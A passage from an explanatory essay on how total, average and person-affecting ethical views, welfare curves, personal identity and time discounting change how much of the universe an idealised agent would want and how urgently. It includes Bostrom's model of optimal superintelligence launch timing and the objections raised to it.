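However, he thought it overconfident to put the chance that some of today's people will survive that long below 1 per cent, given how unreliable technological forecasts have been. If survivors could keep turning extra resources into longer and better lives, even a 1 per cent chance of survival could outweigh everything else. Gustafsson and Kosonen similarly argue in *Prudential Longtermism* that a small chance of anti-ageing treatments and mind uploading could give people who hold person-affecting views a reason to focus on the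 far future.

The agent then wants humanity to survive until it can settle space, and wants today's people to be alive when it does. These aims can conflict because the second favours speed. Bostrom concluded that someone who holds the total view should always put safety ahead of speed, but that someone who holds a person-affecting view has to balance the two.

Most of this urgency concerns medicine rather than galaxies. If an agent could stop people ageing on Earth, it would have much less need to hurry into space. Bostrom's 2026 paper assumes that advanced medicine would still leave a death rate of one in 1,400 a year. At that rate, only one of 8.2 billion people would be left after about 32,000 years, which is less time than light takes to cross the Milky Way. A presentist agent therefore has a use for distant galaxies only if it can make people far safer.

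### When to launch superintelligence

The 2026 paper is about when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and doesn't cover how much of space to settle. It is relevant here because it works out in detail how much risk would be acceptable under a person-affecting view to save time.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so the break-even risk is about 97 per cent. This figure depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If medicine added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33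 per cent.

He then considers delaying the launch while researchers make it safer. In the basic version, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch, and the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times reported in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 95% initial risk |
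|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The best wait is short when progress is fast, because the work is soon done, and when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate afterwards and *r* the rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, this level is 19 per cent. At that point, waiting another year would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but people would lose about as much through the chance of dying before the launch.

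The assumed death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, overstates the harm of waiting because it is more than three times the actual rate of 0.76 per cent. With the actual rate, the same formula gives a launch threshold of 6 per cent risk. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, this means waiting about 20 years instead of 9.4. The right wait is probably somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

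Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less when they already have many. He notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. In his main version, the value of a life rises with its length to the power 0.74, a figure based on studies in health economics. This lowers the break-even risk for an immediate launch from 97 to 93 per cent and lengthens waits somewhat. In a version that discounts later years and makes life after the launch twice as good, the wait with a 50 per cent initial risk and a 10 per cent yearly fall rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. This caution is mild, since someone with these preferences would still risk death for a 60 per cent chance of doubling their remaining life.

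More elaborate versions assume that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause before launching it, usually for a few months to a few years. Bostrom also models safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

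If people expected an effective treatment for ageing to arrive without superintelligence, they would expect fewer deaths from delaying superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, the treatment would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. A 50-year delay would then lead to fewer deaths than a 10-year delay does now.

### Priority for the old and the sick

Within a fixed group, giving priority to the worse off makes an agent want fewer resources, but Bostrom argues that it usually makes the agent want to act sooner. People who are poor or ill have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain, and the old and the sick are less able to wait for better odds. People in poor countries are also less able to wait, because they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

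The result depends on whether the old or the young count as worse off. If people with fewer years left are worse off, priority goes to the old, which favours an earlier launch. If people who have lived fewer years are worse off, priority goes to the young, who can wait longer. Bostrom rejects the second idea with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim.

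Bostrom prefers to consider the total length of each person's life. In rich countries, people around 80 probably have the shortest expected lifespans, since the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer. This again favours an earlier launch, though he is unsure what it implies for poor countries, where many infants die.

Waits would become much longer if a life were essentially complete at about 70. The old would then have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose years of life. Bostrom replies that extra years in old age seem less valuable because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

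### Objections to the launch model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, and mostly their wellbeing rather than their preferences. He suspects that an ordinary person, asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent.

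Critics online made the related point that existing people care about their children and about humanity's future, so a model of what is good for existing people should include those concerns. Bostrom replied that his paper discusses concern for relatives. In it, he argues that love for grandchildren is a reason to wait and love for grandparents is a reason to hurry, so the two roughly cancel. This argument does not address concern for people not yet born.

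Even a little concern for future generations makes the wait before launch much longer in Bostrom's basic model. One reader suggested letting people give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for this purpose. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, this extends the wait from 9.4 years to about 20 and reduces the risk at launch from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

Bostrom doesn't offer the person-affecting view as his considered position. He writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the impersonal perspective for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusions readers will draw. In replies to other critics, Bostrom said that the view might be one part of a more plausible, complex ethics, and that working out what each part implies is useful. He added that governments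 usually consider a much narrower group, since they give little weight to people in other countries.

Other readers objected to what the model leaves out, such as fates worse than death and the possibility of preserving people's brains until medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in preserving brains or extending life would justify longer waits, but thought that few people would choose to have their brains preserved.

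Another objection is that the person-affecting sum does not distinguish a risk to everyone from the certain death of some. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A 96 per cent chance of killing everyone then scores the same as the certain death of 96 per cent of people, with the survivors living for 1,400 years, and the model ranks either above never launching. Many people who might consider the gamble would refuse to kill almost everyone for the benefit of a few. Others would think the gamble worse because it could end humanity, but on the person-affecting view extinction is no worse than the deaths of the people it kills.

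## Whether one mind can use unlimited resources

Agents with average or person-affecting views wanted little in the model because it assumed that welfare rises with the logarithm of resources, so someone who already has a galaxy gains little from another. Neither view requires this assumption. An agent with either view would want as much of the universe as a total-view agent if extra resources could keep improving a single life at a steady rate, but might need very little if there were a limit to how good a life could be.

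### Steady returns and a ceiling

Suppose a life with *r* units has welfare *r* − 1. Subsistence still has a welfare of zero, but each further unit now adds as much as the last. On the average view, the agent does best with one mind, whose welfare is *R* − 1. On the person-affecting view, a group of *N* people gets *R* − *N* in total. At this scale both amounts are almost exactly *R*, so the Milky Way provides one 20-billionth of the attainable value, as on the total view.

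Deaths within the group also stop mattering much, because survivors can use a dead person's share just as well. The person-affecting agent's loss from a year's delay falls from 0.74 per cent to one part in 5 billion if at least one member survives. The agent would let all but one member die to slightly raise its chance of reaching the accessible universe.

Suppose that welfare is *W*(1 − 1/*r*), which can approach *W* but never reach it. Two units give a life half of *W*, and 100 units give it 99 per cent. A hundred stars would then be enough to give each of 8.2 billion people 99 per cent of *W*. The Milky Way would give them all but one part in 120 billion of the welfare that the accessible universe could.

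The table shows the Milky Way's share of attainable value in each case. The average here includes only lives that the agent creates.

| Welfare of a life with *r* units | Total view | Average view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* − 1 | One 20-billionth | One 20-billionth | One 20-billionth |
| ln *r* | One 20-billionth | 67% | 52% |
| *W*(1 − 1/*r*) | One 20-billionth | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

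A total-view agent responds to the ceiling by giving each life two units and creating more lives. An average-view agent does something similar if the background population is large. When the average includes past vertebrates, the Milky Way's share is about 27 per cent, and with 10³³ aliens it is again one 20-billionth.

Slightly diminishing returns do little to limit the demand for resources. Suppose welfare rose with resources to the power 0.74, the same exponent that relates the value of a life to its length in Bostrom's 2026 model. The Milky Way alone would then provide only one 42-millionth of the attainable value on either the average or the person-affecting view.

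### Income and happiness

Research on income suggests that money has diminishing returns for happiness. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* reports the standard finding that higher income predicts greater happiness, most strongly among people with the least income. Some studies of daily moods, rather than people's overall judgement of their lives, find no relationship with income.

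Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers found that average happiness rises with the logarithm of income, which is the curve used in the model. They also found that among the unhappiest 20 per cent, happiness levels off above $100,000 a year. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that they took this threshold from an earlier study instead of estimating it from the new data, and then compared the slopes on either side using a method that allows happiness to jump at the threshold.

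Researchers also disagree about whether happiness reaches a ceiling among the very rich. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans with two wealthy samples, of 49 and 2,129 people, and found that the wealthy were substantially happier. But Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues describe a study of 49 people from the 1983 Forbes rich list, each worth over $125 million, who were only somewhat happier than average earners. Happier people may also earn more, so these comparisons don't establish that money causes the difference. In a study of 137 people who won an average of about $200,000 in a lottery, psychological wellbeing had improved only slightly after two years.

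None of this research covers the vast amounts of resources that matter here. Its subjects also had ordinary human brains and lifespans, and a very capable agent might use resources to change both. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But he thought future technology might turn resources into greater mental powers and much longer lives, and he saw no clear reason why their benefits must decline sharply.

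### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. He thought this was a problem for utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life, but easy to imagine millions of people, who together could have as strong a claim as the monster.

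Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could become utility monsters in several ways. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving wellbeing from resources.

Greater efficiency doesn't by itself make a mind insatiable. Suppose an agent divides resources between 8.2 billion humans, who each get a welfare of ln *r* from *r* units of resources, and one super-beneficiary, who gets 1,000 ln *r*. The agent maximises total welfare by giving the super-beneficiary 1,000 times a human's share, which is only about one 8-millionth of all the resources. If welfare instead rises in proportion to resources, a super-beneficiary that is just 1 per cent more efficient than a human gets everything, including the food people need to survive.

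Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes to super-beneficiaries, which affect demand differently. One is fast reproduction. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a digital mind almost at once, so digital populations could soon vastly outnumber humans. Another is needing fewer resources to live. In one of their examples, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. If existing people could live on that little energy, each would effectively have 120 times as many resources. With logarithmic welfare, this would raise the Milky Way's share on the person-affecting view from 52 to 56 per cent, so the agent would need other galaxies less.

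Digital minds could also think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than humans, and so fit many more years of experience into each calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom expect the benefit to be nearly proportional to the cost of hardware until speeds approach the limits of technology. They point out that people who already exist could gain from this, which makes it especially relevant to person-affecting views. But even if a millionfold increase in speed took a million units per person, everyone alive today would need only 820,000 stars, less than one hundred-thousandth of the Milky Way.

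Engineers could also remove the boredom and tolerance that evolved to limit human enjoyment, though a mind could at most be happy all the time. They might also create more intense pleasures. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, but no single meal matters that much, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. An engineered mind could have pleasures as strong as those pains. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a larger mind might contain more pleasure even after the pleasure had reached its maximum intensity.

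If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a designer could create minds with preferences that take few resources to satisfy, such as that someone press a red button at least once. After that, the mind has no use for further resources. Very strong preferences are harder to define. The usual scale compares an agent's preferences only with one another, so multiplying all the numbers by a million changes nothing. Methods that give every agent equal influence mostly rule out super-beneficiaries with very strong preferences, but they might also give a thermostat as much weight as a person.

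Other theories of welfare include goods such as knowledge, achievement, friendship and moral virtue. A mind might keep learning or pursuing more elaborate projects indefinitely, but it could hardly improve on a perfect moral record.

The last route, the size of a mind, most affects how many resources an agent would want. If larger minds gain welfare more slowly than the resources they use, a total-view agent should build vast numbers of tiny minds. If they gain it faster, the agent should build a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. If welfare grew with the square of resources, even a person-affecting agent would give nearly all its resources to one member of its group, and would bet them all on a 26 per cent chance of doubling them.

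Distance probably limits how large a mind can get. A signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a galaxy-sized mind would either think extremely slowly or consist of parts that mostly thought independently, and those parts might count as separate minds. The expansion of space would eventually cut off communication between distant galaxies. Steady returns are therefore less plausible on the average view, where one mind has to use everything, than on the person-affecting view, where each of 8.2 billion people could move to a couple of galaxies of their own.

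### Longer lives

In the *Existential Choices Symposium*, a 2025 online written debate, one participant assumed that giving more resources to a fixed population would produce ever smaller gains. MacAskill agreed that this was true with today's technology, but thought it might not be if people could extend their lives indefinitely, at least if wellbeing is proportional to the number of happy years lived.

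The other participant also argued that a ceiling makes little practical difference if it is high enough. If a life in the model needed the resources of an entire galaxy to get halfway to its ceiling, the Milky Way would provide 8.2 billion people with about one 6-billionth of the attainable value. MacAskill accepted the point in principle, but thought that people who believe in an upper bound do so because of common-sense intuition, which suggests a low one. He also mentioned the technical argument that the axioms of expected utility theory require a bound when extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. The argument is compatible with a bound of any height.

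In the model, one star can support everyone alive today at subsistence for as long as it shines. If the agent used resources only to extend these people's lives at that level, they would have to live for more than 10³⁰ years to use all the stars in the accessible universe, and the agent would have to store fuel for most of that time.

Accidents would end most lives far sooner. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that someone who didn't age, but had the death rate of an American aged about 30, would have a 27 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and about a two-in-a-million chance of surviving 10,000. Uploading (running a simulation of a person's brain on a computer) might allow much longer lives.

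Some philosophers also worry about boredom. Larry Temkin says he no longer gets much pleasure from his favourite rock music because he has heard it so often. In response, Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that he listen to new music.

### Whether the same person survives

Someone who lived for a billion years might eventually remember nothing of their early life and have nothing in common with the person they had been. A person-affecting agent would have to decide whether it was still helping the same person.

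On one theory, a person survives as long as each stage of their life has psychological links to the next. A billion-year-old can then be the original person even if no early memories remain, and each happy year can count in full. Gustafsson and Kosonen find it more compelling that the connection weakens with each stage. If each year preserves 99 per cent of the links to the year before, the next year of life has a weight of 0.99, and each later year has 99 per cent of the weight of the one before it. An endless life at constant welfare is then worth only 99 happy years to the person now. The first century provides 63 per cent of this value, and the first thousand years nearly all of it.

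This theory puts a ceiling on the value of a longer life. Thinking faster wouldn't help if the links faded with experienced time rather than calendar time. The ceiling would disappear if the quality of life improved quickly enough to offset the fading. A person could also avoid forgetting, but storing ever more memories would use resources. The theory measures how much of the earlier mind survives in the later one, so a mind that grew a billionfold without losing anything would keep its full claim. Growth would weaken the claim if the theory instead measured how much of the later mind came from the earlier one.

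On the average view, the agent also needs to know how many lives to divide by. Suppose a mind exists for a million years and enjoys one unit of welfare each year. If it is one person, that person's lifetime welfare is a million units. If it gradually becomes a new person every thousand years, it is a thousand people with 1,000 units each, and extending its existence beyond the first thousand years does not raise the average.

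### Whether a copy is a new person

Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. If every copy counts in full, a person-affecting agent wants as many resources as a total-view agent.

A compromise is to average the copies' welfare, as if the original person had an equal chance of becoming each of them. Copying would then be pointless in the model, because it only reduces each copy's share. The Milky Way would still provide 52 per cent of the attainable value.

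Gustafsson and Kosonen argue against averaging with an example. Suppose someone will become a simulation that lives for four happy years. Adding a second simulation that lives for one happy year doesn't seem to make the original person worse off. Giving both simulations three years seems better still, because the second gains two years and the first loses only one. Two simulations with three years each should therefore be better for the original person than one with four, but averaging implies that they are worse.

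*A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* considers Anna, who is about to split into two people. If both would have good lives but one life would be much worse than the other, averaging their welfare implies that Anna should want to bribe the surgeon to drop the half of her brain that would become the worse-off person. Averaging can also count additional suffering as an improvement. One successor with a welfare of −100 seems better for Anna than two at −180 and −10, but the two have a higher average, −95.

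If copies instead add up, the agent can keep wanting more resources even with a ceiling on each life and fading links between its years. Gustafsson and Kosonen predict an explosion of simulations, because each one would have its own reason to create more, and they would all compete for computing power. The simulations might avoid this conflict by regularly merging and splitting again, so that they shared most of their future interests, but they would still benefit from more computers. In the model, adding up copies would make an agent want all 20 billion galaxies, even with a ceiling on each life that would otherwise leave it nearly satisfied with a hundred stars.

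## How discounting the future changes reach and haste

A person whose links to their earlier self fade by 1 per cent a year has some reason to care less about the later years of their own life. An agent could discount everyone's welfare in a similar way, by 1 per cent for each year until someone enjoys it. Even on the total view, such an agent would have almost no interest in other galaxies. But it would lose far more from each year of delay than an agent that weighs all years equally.

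### Risk, wealth and time itself

Economists discount future benefits for several reasons, most of which aren't about time itself. One is that the benefit may never arrive. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) note in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that heavy discounting is rational in a dangerous environment, because nobody there can count on surviving to enjoy a later reward. People may also be richer in future, so an extra pound will do less for them.

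Pure time preference discounts later welfare even if that welfare is certain to arrive and the recipient is no richer. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom keeps it separate from the chance of dying, because his model already includes that chance and would otherwise count it twice.

The same applies to wealth in the simple model. If someone's resources grow by 2 per cent a year, the benefit of an extra unit falls by about 2 per cent a year under the logarithmic formula, which makes a separate discount unnecessary. A total-view agent can avoid even this fall by using the later unit to support a new life.

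A 1 per cent yearly chance of losing everything lowers expected value exactly as a 1 per cent rate of pure time preference does. But an agent can reduce the risk. Ord points out that a civilisation with independent settlements around many stars would be much harder to destroy, just as a species usually outlives its members. An agent whose discounting came only from risk would therefore become more patient as it spread. Pure time preference is part of the objective, so greater safety wouldn't change it.

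### Arguments about pure time preference

People seem to have pure time preference, so an objective meant to reflect what people want might have to include it. People also care more about their children than about descendants a thousand years from now. This may have more to do with closeness than with when the descendants live, since a mother wouldn't love her daughter less because the girl was born after a long period in frozen storage.

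A stronger argument for discounting is that, without it, gains to future people can justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. Suppose 100 million generations will follow this one, and a policy would give each of them an extra millionth of a unit of welfare. The gains add up to 100 units, so an agent that maximises the undiscounted sum would adopt the policy even if it took 99 units from people alive today. If happy generations went on forever, the sum would be infinite, and the agent couldn't use it to tell a good endless future from a better one. A finite supply of energy may rule out an infinite sum, but a long finite future could still justify extreme sacrifices.

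The main argument against pure time preference is that a headache hurts just as much whatever the date. The economist Frank Ramsey called such discounting ethically indefensible in 1928. Even at 1 per cent a year, one person's welfare today outweighs the equal welfare of 2 × 10³¹ people living about 7,200 years from now, as many as the model's accessible universe could support. An agent built 2,000 years ago with the same rate would have sacrificed more than 480 million people alive today to save one person alive then.

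Sandberg and colleagues say that it makes economic sense to discount the prices of goods, but it may not make sense to discount wellbeing, which is what the goods are for. They also suggest that whoever acts on the largest scales will probably have a low discount rate, because a civilisation with a high one would never start projects that take millions of years. This is a prediction about which agents will expand, and doesn't show that a low rate is morally right.

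Anyone who gives an agent a discount rate must also specify whose time it applies to. A digital mind could pause for a million years and experience no wait. Travellers on a ship moving at very nearly the speed of light would experience much less time than people on Earth. If the rate applied to experienced time, a long pause or a fast journey would only slightly reduce the value of what came afterwards. The calculations below apply the rate to time on Earth.

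### Expansion at near the speed of light

Suppose a total-view agent expands in every direction at close to the speed of light, through space where the stars are evenly spaced. After *t* years it controls a sphere with a radius of about *t* light years. The number of stars in the sphere is proportional to its volume, and so to *t*³. If every star supports the same amount of welfare each year, the welfare produced in year *t* is *kt*³, where *k* depends on the density of stars and the yearly welfare per star.

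With pure time preference at a rate *d*, welfare in year *t* has a weight of *e*^(−*dt*). The agent's score is the sum of the weighted welfare over all future years:

*V* = ∫ *kt*³*e*^(−*dt*) d*t* = 6*k* / *d*⁴.

This result comes from substituting *u* = *dt*, which turns the integral into *k*/*d*⁴ times the integral of *u*³*e*^(−*u*) from zero to infinity, which is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6. Because the result is proportional to 1/*d*⁴, halving the discount rate makes the future 16 times as valuable compared with the present.

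Discounted welfare rises at first because the number of stars in the sphere grows faster than the discount rate, *d*. The growth rate is 3/*t* a year, so it slows over time, and discounted welfare starts to fall when it drops below *d*. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, that happens after 300 years. Half of all the discounted value arises in the first 367 years, and about 99 per cent within 1,000 years, when the agent is at most 1,000 light years from Earth.

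If the agent stopped there and kept using the stars it had, it would lose only 0.3 per cent of the attainable value. There are about four stars per thousand cubic light years near the Sun, so a sphere of that density with a radius of 1,000 light years contains about 17 million stars, or one 6,000th of the Milky Way's stars in the model.

The value of a star falls steadily with its distance, because the agent can't use the star before reaching it. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a star 1,000 light years away is worth about 1/22,000 as much as a nearby one. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so the weight on welfare there has more than 10,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

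Discounting therefore limits how far the agent wants to go, but it doesn't make the agent cautious. The score is still proportional to *k*, so the agent would still be indifferent between taking and refusing a gamble with an even chance of doubling the output of every star it will ever control or losing everything. If its discount rate is 1 per cent, it will ignore Andromeda but might risk every life near the Sun on such a gamble if the odds were slightly better than even.

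The views also still differ within the smaller region. Suppose a person-affecting agent serves 8.2 billion people who never die and who start with the resources of one star. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, it could stop expanding after 100 light years and still achieve 92 per cent of its attainable value. A total-view agent that stopped at the same distance would achieve 8 per cent of its own.

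### What a year's delay costs

If the agent starts a year late, every later benefit arrives a year late. This multiplies the score by *e*^(−*d*), so at a discount rate of 1 per cent the agent loses about 1 per cent of the attainable value. This is slightly more than the 0.74 per cent that a person-affecting agent loses in a year because of deaths.

Without discounting, delay loses value mainly because galaxies move out of reach. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which implies that each year of delay loses at most about a billionth of the value. Ord puts the loss even lower, at one part in 5 billion per year, and concludes in *The precipice* (2020) that receding galaxies don't justify a "grand strategy of haste".

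The table compares discount rates. The last column gives the longest delay the agent would accept to raise its chance of success by 1 per cent of its current level.

| Yearly discount rate | Discounted welfare peaks after | 99% of value arises within | Loss from a year's delay | Longest acceptable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 years | 1,000 years | 1% | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 3,000 years | 10,000 years | 0.1% | 10 years |
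| One in a million | 3 million years | 10 million years | One part in a million | 10,000 years |
| None | No peak | No limit | One part in 5 billion | 50 million years |

A discount rate of one in a million a year would hardly matter in ordinary life, since it lowers the weight on welfare a century from now by only 0.01 per cent. But for a total-view agent, Andromeda's welfare would have about 8 per cent of the weight of welfare today, and more distant groups of galaxies would count for practically nothing. If Andromeda is otherwise as valuable as the Milky Way, the Milky Way provides about 92 per cent of the attainable value, compared with one 20-billionth without discounting. Yet this agent would hurry 5,000 times as much as one with no discount.

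Even a discount rate of one in a billion per year would make half of the accessible universe nearly worthless to an agent. The more distant half of its galaxies take over 30 billion years to reach, and welfare that far in the future would have less than a ten-trillionth of the weight of welfare today. An agent would need a much lower rate to care about the whole region.

Greater speed is also worth less to an impatient agent. A ship that travels 1 per cent faster can reach about 3 per cent more space in the same time. An agent with a discount rate of 1 per cent would wait about three years for such a ship, while an agent that doesn't discount would wait about 150 million years.

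### Rates that fall over time

People often discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Someone might pay a lot to receive a reward today instead of tomorrow, but not care whether it came in 1,000 days or 1,001. One formula with this pattern gives welfare in year *t* a weight of 100/(100 + *t*). The yearly discount rate starts at 1 per cent, falls to 0.5 per cent after 100 years and reaches 0.1 per cent after 900.

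This agent would behave very differently from one with a constant rate of 1 per cent. Once *t* is much larger than 100, the weight falls roughly as 1/*t* and the number of stars grows as *t*³, so discounted welfare grows as *t*² until the agent reaches the limits of the accessible universe. Most of the value then lies billions of years away. The agent would want nearly every galaxy, but would have little reason to hurry, because the discount rate that far ahead is below one in a billion a year.

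If the rate instead fell from 1 per cent to one in a million and stayed there, the lower rate would determine how far the agent wanted to go. Uncertainty about the correct rate has a similar effect. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that the rate should be 1 per cent, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it should be one in a million. If the agent averages the scores under the two rates, weighted by probability, and gives present welfare the same weight in both, the lower rate contributes about 10¹⁴ times as much to the average, so the agent's plans will depend almost entirely on a rate it thinks is probably wrong.

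Falling rates can also make an agent change its mind as time passes. Suppose it uses the formula above and can either harvest a star in 1,000 years or wait one more year and get 0.5 per cent more from it. Today the extra year seems worthwhile, because the rate at that distance is only about 0.09 per cent. But if the agent always measures time from the present, then when the date arrives, the rate for the next year will be 1 per cent, and it will harvest the star immediately. An agent with a constant rate wouldn't reverse its plan like this.

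Bostrom describes a swimmer who plans to get into cold water but keeps hesitating. A constant discount rate could explain this only if it were about 50 per cent a minute, which would be absurd in any other part of life. He suggests that a temporary pause on superintelligence could become permanent in the same way, if people decided "not today" each time the launch date arrived.

### Where the cubic model breaks down

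The calculation assumes evenly spaced stars, which works reasonably well for the first thousand light years. Beyond that, the agent would start to leave the thin disc that contains most of the Milky Way's stars, so the number of stars it reached would grow more slowly than *t*³. It would take at least 130,000 years to reach the far edge of the disc, and then a long time to reach another large galaxy. Ord says matter looks evenly spread only over distances greater than about 300 million light years. The model's dates for a rate of one in a million are therefore rough, which is why the comparison with Andromeda treats the two galaxies separately.

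Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) uses cubic growth to examine whether people today can predictably improve the distant future, and discusses further limits. Over billions of years, the expansion of space makes travel harder and usable energy becomes scarcer. Both effects reduce the value of the distant future, so they matter most to an agent that discounts the future little or not at all.

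The speed of expansion matters at any discount rate. Tarsney assumes a tenth of the speed of light, although he cites an argument that speeds above nine tenths are achievable. Collisions with gas and dust might keep ships slower inside a galaxy than between galaxies. At a tenth of the speed of light, the score is a thousandth of what it would be at the speed of light. With a 1 per cent discount rate, 99 per cent of the value then lies within 100 light years, but discounted welfare still peaks after 300 years and a year's delay still loses 1 per cent of the value. At the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, the agent would travel less than a tenth of a light year in 1,000 years, and would reach another star too late for welfare there to have much weight.

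In Tarsney's model, the yearly chance that some event will undo what a person has achieved takes the place of the discount rate. He compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on health programmes that would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Reducing existential risk does more expected good only if the yearly chance is below about 0.0135 per cent. This threshold depends on a guess that $1 million could raise the chance of survival by two parts in 100 trillion. As with the discount rate, the value of expansion depends on the fourth power of the yearly chance, so the comparison is sensitive to it.

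The model also assumes that a star produces its full output as soon as the agent reaches it. If the necessary habitats or computers took 500 years to build, a discount rate of 1 per cent a year would reduce the weight of the resulting welfare to less than a hundredth of its original value. An agent with that rate might put more effort into using nearby stars quickly than into reaching distant ones.

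### Discounting the years of people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper applies pure time preference to the lives of people who already exist. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch are worth only about 33 years, because most of those years come so late that they add little value. The 40 years expected without a launch are worth about 18. Discounting lowers the break-even risk for an immediate launch from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

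Discounting can therefore make people less willing to risk their lives for a very long future. If each year of life after the launch would be no better than a year of life now, discounting always favours waiting longer. But if life after the launch would be much better, waiting postpones that improvement, and discounting lowers the value of getting it later. Bostrom finds that if the improvement is large enough, discounting favours launching sooner.

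His model gives a formula for the best time to launch. As before, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. Let *Q* be how many times better each year of life is after the launch. The best time is when the risk has fallen to

[*m*₀ + *d* − (*m*₁ + *d*)/*Q*] / (*m*₀ + *d* + *r*).

The table shows the resulting waits when the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

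| Life after the launch | Wait with no discount | Wait with a 3% discount |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 1,000 times as good | 9.1 years | 3.6 years |

In this example, the effect reverses when life after the launch is about 23 per cent better than life now. Advocates of superintelligence usually promise a much larger improvement, so on their assumptions a 3 per cent rate would favour an earlier launch. However, even if life after the launch were infinitely better, the agent would still wait about three and a half years, because a failed launch would prevent anyone from enjoying it.

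Bostrom notes that people who had stopped dying before the launch could still want to launch fairly soon if they discounted the future, expected much better lives afterwards and kept making progress on safety. A 3 per cent discount reduces the value of a postponed better life slightly more than his assumed death rate of 2.5 per cent a year does.

### Capturing resources early and using them late

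An agent with no time preference might still take control of resources long before using them, because galaxies are moving out of reach now but the same energy may support more computing later. Sandberg and colleagues propose that advanced civilisations would expand early, store what they captured and stay inactive until the universe was colder. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

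The energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature. The background radiation that fills space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years, the universe will have cooled to its lowest possible temperature, and the same energy could in principle erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. By this calculation, the Earth's mass could eventually power more computing than the whole observable universe could today.

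The practical gain would probably be much smaller. Sandberg and colleagues expect physical limits on computer hardware to become the main constraint at around a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, which the universe will reach in about 270 billion years. The saving by then would be a factor of a few hundred million. Computers would also have to run slowly to avoid heating themselves, and a message would take hundreds of millions of years to cross a civilisation the size of a supercluster. Slow communication would matter less to a total-view agent than to one that wanted a single huge mind, because separate groups of happy people don't need to stay in contact.

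Expansion would still be more urgent than computing, because galaxies are receding. The burning of stars is a smaller problem if the agent can convert matter into energy efficiently. Ord says that stars release less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent. An agent that could use only starlight would have a stronger reason to arrive early, though the smallest stars will burn for trillions of years.

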